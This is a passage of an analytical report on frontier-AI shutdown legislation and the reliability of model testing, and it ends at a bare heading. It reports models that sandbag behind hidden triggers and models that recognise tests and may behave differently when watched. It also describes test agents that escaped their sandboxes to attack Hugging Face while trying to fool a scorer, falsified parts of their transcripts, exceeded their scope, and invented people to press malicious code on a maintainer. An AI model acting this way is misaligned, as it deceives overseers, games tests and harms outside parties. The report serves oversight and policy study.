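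Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

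Requiring a court to approve a shutdown order first is the strongest protection in any of these proposals against an official with a grudge. Approval needn't be very slow, since American judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so when the danger is obvious. Cases with disputed test results would be harder, because the government would have to persuade a judge with no technical training while the model stayed in use and the developer's experts argued that the tests were flawed.

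The table compares the main terms.

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Time limits, review or penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer, or a court if the attorney general sued | Conditions in the developer's protocol; for a suit, a violation causing harm or an imminent threat | No fixed time limit; a court decides before any compulsory halt |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90; hearing in the department, then federal court |
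| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Listed events, including attempted concealment | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy runs the tests | Failure to comply with the testing programme | No release until the developer complies; at least $1 million a day |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Court review comes before the halt |
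| OpenAI's blueprint | Developer | No power for the evaluator to block a release | Release can go ahead after a deadline |

### What would happen to state powers

The FRONTIER Act might let California adopt the shutdown power that Newsom recommended in November 2026 but not the mandatory independent oversight that would go with it. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. Shutdown orders are not on that list, and the clause that makes the emergency section exclusive applies only to federal officials.

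If this reading is right, California could order Calloway to stop Alder but could not require the audits it would need to decide when to do so. It would have to rely on federal reports. State attorneys general can choose to receive these, including the IVO's referrals, but California would have no say in what the IVO looks for.

Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill aims to displace. A single national audit would spare developers from preparing slightly different evidence for each state. But if the federal office is slow to start, displacing the state laws early would leave a period with less oversight than now. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the first IVOs are operating.

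### Does the trigger come too late?

Safety advocates object that a trigger based on imminent catastrophe comes too late. By the time officials can show that mass harm is close, someone may have stolen the model's weights or an agent may have spread to other companies' computers. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is also high. A model could contribute to 40 deaths and $900 million in damage without reaching either of the Act's figures, though officials could still act if they foresaw greater harm.

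The usual reply is that suspension is extreme and that milder measures can deal with distant risks. If an attack is a year away, Calloway has time to improve its filters and the government has time to run more tests. This is a good argument when the model stays on Calloway's servers, because an order next month will work about as well as one today.

It is a bad argument when the chance to act is about to disappear. Suppose Calloway plans to publish Alder's weights on June 1. Testers see a 5% chance that someone will use the weights for an attack that costs $10 billion, probably about two years later. A delay would give defenders time to prevent the attack and would cost $100 million. The expected loss from publishing is

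0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million,

or five times the cost of the delay. Yet the attack is two years off, so on the narrow reading there is no imminent risk on May 31, and from June 1 no order can bring the weights back. The law should therefore ask how soon an order will stop being useful, as well as how soon the harm will occur. The literal reading of "present or impending" would allow this, but Congress could say so explicitly.

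Developers and civil-liberties critics have the opposite worry, that officials could misuse a vague trigger. An official could threaten to suspend a company's model because the company had criticised the government or refused it a contract. The threat alone might be enough to make the company give in, since few companies could comfortably lose 45 days of revenue. The literal reading makes such threats easier, because almost any frontier model could pose some foreseeable risk of mass harm.

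The FRONTIER Act's supporters can point to the Secretary's burden of proof, the notice to Congress, and the duty to lift an order once the developer has met its conditions. Together these would make it hard to sustain a long suspension on false grounds.

These checks are weaker against an order that lasts only a short time. The Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might never hear of a provisional order that lapsed. Congress would know, but the Secretary's party might control the relevant committees.

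More precise triggers would help with both complaints, because an official can act sooner on a defined event and has less room to invent one. However, the Kill Switch Act's list includes a "loss-of-control scenario", which is almost as open to interpretation as "imminent catastrophic risk". A very precise list would also miss dangers that nobody had thought of when Congress wrote it.

Quicker court review would do more. If a judge had to confirm each provisional order within a week, an abusive official could do much less damage, and Congress could more safely let the Secretary act on earlier signs of danger. The FRONTIER Act instead sets a demanding trigger, at least on the narrow reading, and allows a wait of up to 45 days for a judge. Anthropic's draft provides for a judge's review but keeps the demanding trigger.

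### The lawsuit seeking a halt

Without waiting for Congress, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

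Those warnings may help show that the companies knew of a danger, but they are weaker evidence about any particular model. A judge who agreed that frontier AI was dangerous in general would still have to decide which models to stop and what the companies must do before resuming. The emergency bills at least require an official to answer these questions, whereas a judge would have to answer them from the evidence that the two sides chose to present.

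The FRONTIER Act would probably not prevent suits of this kind. It preserves state laws that apply to businesses in general and do not target AI developers, and its limits on federal officials do not apply to private groups. Even if Congress gave the Secretary of Commerce sole federal authority over emergency halts, a developer could still face a request in state court for a much longer halt.

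## Experiments on whether tests reveal what a model can do

Researchers can check how far to trust test results by rerunning a test with one condition changed, or by testing a model whose hidden ability they already know. So far, testers have found it easier to bring out a hidden ability than to tell whether a model was hiding one.

### How much scores change with better elicitation

A model's score can depend on how much computing it may use during the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger computing budgets than testers normally allow. They measured the budgets in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Each model tried each task ten times and could keep submitting new answers. In half of the attempts, it learned whether each answer was right.

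| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
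| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems, so the averages are rough. On HealthBench, a token budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. This may reflect a real limit of the models, or they may have needed a different kind of help than extra tokens.

The cyberattack results are more relevant to dangerous capabilities. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On a longer simulated attack, three of five models were still improving at the limit of 100 million. The scores of these models at the limit therefore understate what they could do with more tokens. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks, so a test that keeps the same small budget every year may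 miss more and more of the progress.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was correct. This overstates how useful a model is to someone who can't tell the right answer from the wrong ones. A hacker usually can, because a break-in either works or fails, but someone following a laboratory protocol may have to wait days to find out. Large-budget scores are therefore probably a better guide to what a model can do in cyberattacks than in biology. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it.

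Scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can matter even more. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems on a software-engineering benchmark with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Part of that gain may not appear on other tasks, because developers often design the best scaffolds around a particular benchmark.

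Strong models can now build scaffolds for weaker ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini scored higher with such a scaffold in all 72 runs, by 0.275 on average. The tasks involved working out what other people believe or intend, so the result may not hold for hacking. GPT-5.4-mini itself had not changed, which is a problem for a regulator. If Calloway's model, Alder, fails a test in March, a stronger model released in September might build a scaffold that lets Alder pass.

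Refusals can also hide an ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, where a score of 80% suggests a dangerous level of ability. Astra scored 63%, but refused or only partly answered many of the questions. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is probably between the two, so this test alone can't show whether Astra reaches the threshold.

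It isn't obvious how much elicitation is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques improved results on a cyberattack benchmark up to 20-fold. The paper suggests matching the effort of a motivated attacker, but acknowledges that there will always be another way to raise a score. An official therefore has to decide which attacker the test should imitate, since a foreign intelligence service can spend far more than a lone criminal.

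### Whether testers can detect sandbagging

In an auditing game, one team hides something in a model and another team tries to find it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, organised such a game at the UK's AI Security Institute. A "red team" prepared five models and trained two to sandbag, meaning that they did badly on some tests unless a secret trigger appeared in the input. The researchers could use the trigger to prove that these models had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, though some behaved oddly in ways that might arouse suspicion. A "blue team" of three or four people then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

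In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models, and the only model it was willing to release was a sandbagger.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. This time it got two out of five right, still slightly worse than the average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

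Training was much better at restoring performance than these results suggest. A single correct worked example from a test was enough to restore the full ability of both sandbagging models. The blue team caught one of them this way, but ran out of time to try it on the test where the other was underperforming. But training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

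Whether Alder was hiding an ability may not matter much to an official who wants to know if the model is dangerous. If Alder can carry out a serious cyberattack after a little training, the official should worry either way. Whether it hid the ability matters more for deciding how far to trust Alder's other results.

The method is limited in practice because the example has to come from the same test. Training on other tests, where the models had not been sandbagging, did not restore the hidden ability. Testers can easily write out the answer to a science question, but they may not have a correct example of an attack that nobody has carried out, or want to create one.

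Taylor and colleagues studied only ten models, including five in an easier practice game, and one blue team. The red team also trained its models directly to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. A model that sandbags without being trained to do so could be harder to restore to full performance through training, but easier to catch if it plans the deception in its written reasoning.

Other detection methods depend on the testers' access to the model. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) surveys five approaches. One adds random noise to a model's weights, which can disrupt the underperformance while leaving much of the ability intact. Another uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. A tester who can only send the model questions cannot use either.

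Probes are not yet dependable. They did better than transcript reading in the auditing game, but also raised false alarms. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) says that their performance varies from model to model and that they generalise poorly across types of deception. Research on sandbagging could help bad actors as well as testers. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) warns that they could use its findings to train models that resist detection.

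Testers can also read a model's reasoning, but this has become less reliable. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and avoid detection, the company's monitors missed most cases, and it concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. The experiment measured Astra's ability to sandbag when instructed, so it doesn't show whether Astra would do so unasked.

### How often models recognise a test

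In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported evaluation awareness in openly available models. Later that year, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* found that larger models in the Llama, Gemma and Phi families were better at detecting tests. If that pattern continues, the models regulators most need to test will also be the hardest to test without their noticing.

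A model's internal activity can indicate that it is being tested even when its output doesn't mention a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal activity of six open models as they read real users' messages and benchmark questions. Given one of each, a probe at each model's most informative layer would pick out the benchmark question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

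The models rarely said that they suspected a test. Each model answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test three times, and at least 93.9% of its answers showed no sign of suspicion. The models were barely more likely to mention a test on the questions where the probe detected the strongest signal.

The probe result may reflect only the difference in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat, not any awareness of being watched. There is some evidence of a closer link, because when Heidari and colleagues shifted the internal activity of four models towards the test-like pattern, at least three of them mentioned tests more often.

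Frontier models show awareness much more often in safety tests. In the table below, the UK institute's figures come from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), and those from Apollo Research, an outside tester, come from OpenAI's system card. Anthropic's come from its Mythos 5.2 system card, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The testers used different scenarios and counted different things, so only figures from the same tester are comparable.

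| Tester | What counted as awareness | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mentioning a possible test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.3% |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mentioning a possible test | Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | 17.1% |
| Apollo Research | Awareness in written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo Research | Awareness in written reasoning | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
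| Anthropic | Internal signs linked to a choice | Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Anthropic | Internal signs linked to a choice | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Astra's rate of mentioning tests rose to 50.6% at its highest reasoning setting. The rate doesn't rise with every release, since Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet 4.5. Fewer mentions may not mean less awareness, because Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness and did not always mention it.

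More realistic tests can be harder for models to recognise. Souly and colleagues built a close simulation of a real coding tool, then asked models to tell its transcripts from records of real coding sessions at the institute. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. But the models could still recognise scenarios that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

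Souly and colleagues think some of this may be unavoidable because high-stakes tasks are themselves suspicious. Testers can make a fake company look real, but a model may reasonably suspect a test whenever a stranger asks for help with a dangerous pathogen.

### Whether recognising a test changes what models do

A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts a result only if that awareness changes the model's behavior. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation changed how much their own values biased their answers. This suggests that the models had not already been treating the prompt as a test when it lacked that statement.

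Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal signs of test awareness, and the model then deceived somewhat more often, though the company considered the effect modest. Ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look slightly more honest than it was, unless the suppression disturbed something else in it.

Mythos 5.2's figure of 43% is harder to interpret. It covers only cases where awareness of being tested seemed to shape a choice, but cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. A model that double-checks its work because it suspects a test is much less worrying than one that abandons a plan to deceive for the same reason.

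OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested could explain an apparent improvement in safety. It replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so Astra might have misbehaved less only because it recognised the test more often.

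When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had shown awareness of being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This is good evidence that the awareness Astra wrote down does not explain the improvement. The comparison can't rule out awareness that Astra didn't write down. This gap matters because the open models rarely mentioned a test even when a probe could detect it.

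Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In one version of a simulated hacking exercise by the UK institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know whether this influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only because it correctly judged the targets to be fake, the exercise overstates the danger. Some danger would remain even then, because in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

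Some testers have concluded that models' awareness of being tested makes their results too hard to interpret. Apollo spent three days testing Astra for deception and sabotage, and decided that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model.

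### Whether scores predict real-world danger

Even an honest, fully elicited score can be a poor measure of danger if the test differs too much from the real task. How well a test measures what it is supposed to measure is called its "construct validity". *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences and called for better standards for establishing it. Such a review can show whether a benchmark's makers have justified the link between its scores and a real ability, but finding out how strong the link is requires measuring the real outcome.

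In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the people who judged success did not know which group a participant was in.

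AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%.

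The effect was much smaller than benchmark scores would have led readers to expect, given that leading models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks. Participants struggled to get accurate answers for the harder tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A written test measures what the model knows, but the trial's results also depended on whether a beginner could ask the right question and then do the work by hand.

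The trial doesn't show that current models are safe. On one set of virology questions, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, while Astra, released a year after the trial, scored 55.8%. An attacker might also have training, colleagues and more than eight weeks. But an attacker would have to obtain materials and work in secret, while the participants had a fully equipped laboratory. The trial's results could therefore understate or overstate the real danger.

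*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a quicker study done entirely on computers. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did coding tasks, usually one each. This kind of study can measure how much a model helps people find answers or write code, but it leaves out the manual work that most participants in the laboratory trial failed to complete.

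Laboratory trials are too slow for an emergency. This trial took eight weeks, longer than the 45 days that a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last, and the results appeared six months later. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models. An official will usually have to act on written tests and use the latest trial to judge how much weight those tests deserve.

The gap between test and reality is probably smaller for cyberattacks, because the model can carry out the attack itself. The gap still depends on whether anyone is defending the test network and whether its software is as well protected as a real company's.

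### What an official could conclude from a clean result

Suppose Calloway shows an official that Alder failed every task in a cyberattack test. The official could conclude that Alder is unlikely to do those tasks reliably with the same tools and budget, provided it was trying. The evidence would be much stronger if Alder still failed after the testers trained it on correct examples, because such training restored the hidden ability in both of the auditing game's sandbagging models.

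The official could not conclude that Alder would fail with ten times the budget, especially if its partial progress was still increasing when the test stopped. The result could also become outdated, because someone might build a better scaffold. The official should ask how performance changed with the budget and set a date for repeating the test.

A clean result on a test of Alder's behaviour would be weaker evidence. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of behavioural tests can't distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when something suggests a test. The official would therefore need other evidence, such as the model's internal activity or its record in real use, though the argument doesn't show that models of the second kind are common. Developers also revise their judgements after incidents. By September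 2026, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

In biology, a low score on a written test could be more informative than a high one. If Alder couldn't answer basic laboratory questions even with its refusals removed, it probably wouldn't help a novice much in a real laboratory, whereas a high score leaves open whether the novice could use the answers. But frontier models now rarely score that low. Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning thresholds on three of the four tests of whether it could help novices. OpenAI treated the model as dangerous in this area as a precaution, while noting that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

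## What testing frontier models in practice has shown

Outside testers can usually test a model before its release only if the developer agrees. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to models through voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, according to Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper. These agreements can extend to tests with the developer's cyberattack filters switched off.

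### Access to models and records

Testers may have only a few days with a new model. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026. OpenAI launched the model soon afterwards, about two weeks before AISI published the results.

CAISI, the US testing body, sometimes works with AISI. In April 2024 the US and UK governments agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. AISI lists two joint pre-release tests from later that year, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A joint assessment in 2026 found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models in cyberattack ability.

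Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays this small, suspending a closed model for its hacking ability may gain officials only about half a year before anyone can download a similar one.

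METR, the non-profit evaluator, got much closer access after OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face in July 2026. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. The work was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

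METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the published version. It allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI had more than a hundred. METR did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident, which is probably what a regulator would most want to know.

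The investigators admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A company has some influence over testers if it decides whether to invite them again, even when it doesn't pay them.

There was also far more material than three people could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". A small part of the relevant activity was missing from their data. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, so they could not confirm its claims.

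### How quickly the UK's cyber results went out of date

AISI tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, partly on simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

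AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for models to find, and it followed many of the practices experts recommend for real companies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results.

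| Model | Network | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429 and lasted 42.6 hours, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, so the price of an attempt would deter few attackers.

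Luck can't explain the difference from April. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, since

0.78^12 ≈ 0.05.

The true rate is therefore probably higher than that. By the same standard, 3 successes in 10 would be surprising if the true rate were above about 61%. The April network was also the easier one.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The results help show what the models can do once someone has removed or got around the safeguards, but they don't show how well a criminal would do with the public version, or how either model would fare against a company whose security team was watching.

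AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyberattack ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing this, but its network has no active defenders, so it is arguably only partly hardened.

The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware in September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any at the top "Elite" level. This result is compatible with AISI's because the tests used different targets. But an official who had seen only Irregular's result would probably have been much less worried than one who had seen only AISI's.

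AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last a lot longer. The pace at which models are improving may explain why it didn't. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete on their own, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. A network like Zero Energy takes five months to build, and at the faster rate the task length more than doubles in that time.

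An official who relied on the April result in November would have believed that the best models sometimes broke into a weak network. AISI also now has no network that these two models fail on, so it can't use its tests to set an upper limit on their ability.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test without the usual safeguards, to measure the models' full ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be very persistent and never intended to release it.

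OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents got past these barriers by exploiting previously unknown flaws in supporting software. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that coordinated through an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

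OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 shows that staff had several chances to notice the danger earlier.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and shut the service down |
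| July 7 | Cyber tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alert about other agent activity prompts a new investigation at OpenAI |
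| July 20 | The companies match stolen login credentials, and OpenAI realises that its agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident |

The victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. OpenAI made the connection partly by luck, because the July 19 alert concerned activity inside its own systems that had not contributed to the intrusion. Without that alert, the search might have taken longer.

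The mistake on July 5 seems more serious than the delay after July 16. By July 5, OpenAI's responders had found agents in control of an internal service. They fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders of the incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand how much the agents were cooperating. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force and the takeover had counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it to officials within 72 hours. That deadline would have fallen on July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

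Stopping the models took longer than finding them. OpenAI had shut down all known work involving the prototype's family of models by July 23, then found another version on July 29 and shut that down too. Although OpenAI had more information about its own computers than any government would have, it took nine days from July 20 to find every version.

### Why the agents did it

Both investigations trace the attack to impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, and many kept looking for a way.

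OpenAI also found that the longer agents were allowed to work, the more likely they were to join in. Testers need large computing budgets and disabled safeguards to see a model's full ability, but those conditions may also make the model more dangerous to run.

Training had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's review found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the prototype's training runs, and that some had earned rewards for getting results this way. In later experiments, when OpenAI gave agents the software and instructions that its customers' agents use, their tendency to attack outside systems fell more than 100-fold. These experiments were preliminary, but they suggest that the same models would launch such attacks less often in ordinary use than one would expect from the incident.

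The investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly assumed the scorer would check how they got them.

Better protection for the answers might have prevented the attack if OpenAI is right, but the agents would still have had a reason to break in if METR is. METR's account is more convincing on this point because it explains why agents that already had the answers kept searching, though METR studied only part of the data.

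METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the records its graders and monitors rely on. The two findings may concern different records, but an auditor should not rely on an agent's transcript alone to confirm what the agent did.

### Tests that reached the public

The UK government's testers had a similar problem two weeks later, though no agent escaped. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access, as was then normal for its cyber tests, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval. The project's human maintainer refused to approve it, and AISI found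 no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) went beyond the test's scope, compared with 1 of 35 for Sol. That is a high rate for a single test, but AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

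AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but that alert came on July 28, and the activity had begun on July 25. The alert came from general security monitoring that was not designed for the test. Faulty instructions had also made success within the rules appear impossible to some agents. This resembles the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, though some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

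Anthropic searched old records of its own tests and on July 30 disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious cases, in which Claude had run commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged that the cases had minimal impact.

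### Rules for containing a test

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has also built, which monitors for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a small shutdown system for the test itself, and it works faster than the general monitoring at AISI, which took three days to raise an alarm.

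AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Checking for a solution usually takes little effort and would have removed part of the incentive behind both July incidents. But it is hard for the most difficult tasks, because a task that no model has solved may be impossible or just beyond today's models.

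Containment also makes tests less realistic. A real attacker has internet access, so a model tested without it may score lower than it would if an attacker were using it. The model may also be more likely to recognise that it is being tested. AISI hopes that finer network controls will preserve most of the realism, for example by letting an agent download the tools it needs while blocking it from contacting strangers. This seems better in the long term than cutting off internet access completely, although cutting it off is reasonable while a tester is still finding out what went wrong.

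A law that gives a government the power to test models should therefore set containment rules for the government as well as for developers. AISI is one of the most experienced testers in the world, yet its agents approached real people for three days before anyone there noticed. The setup error in its November test caused no reported harm, but it shows that mistakes in building test environments still happen after a serious incident.

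### When the first account is wrong

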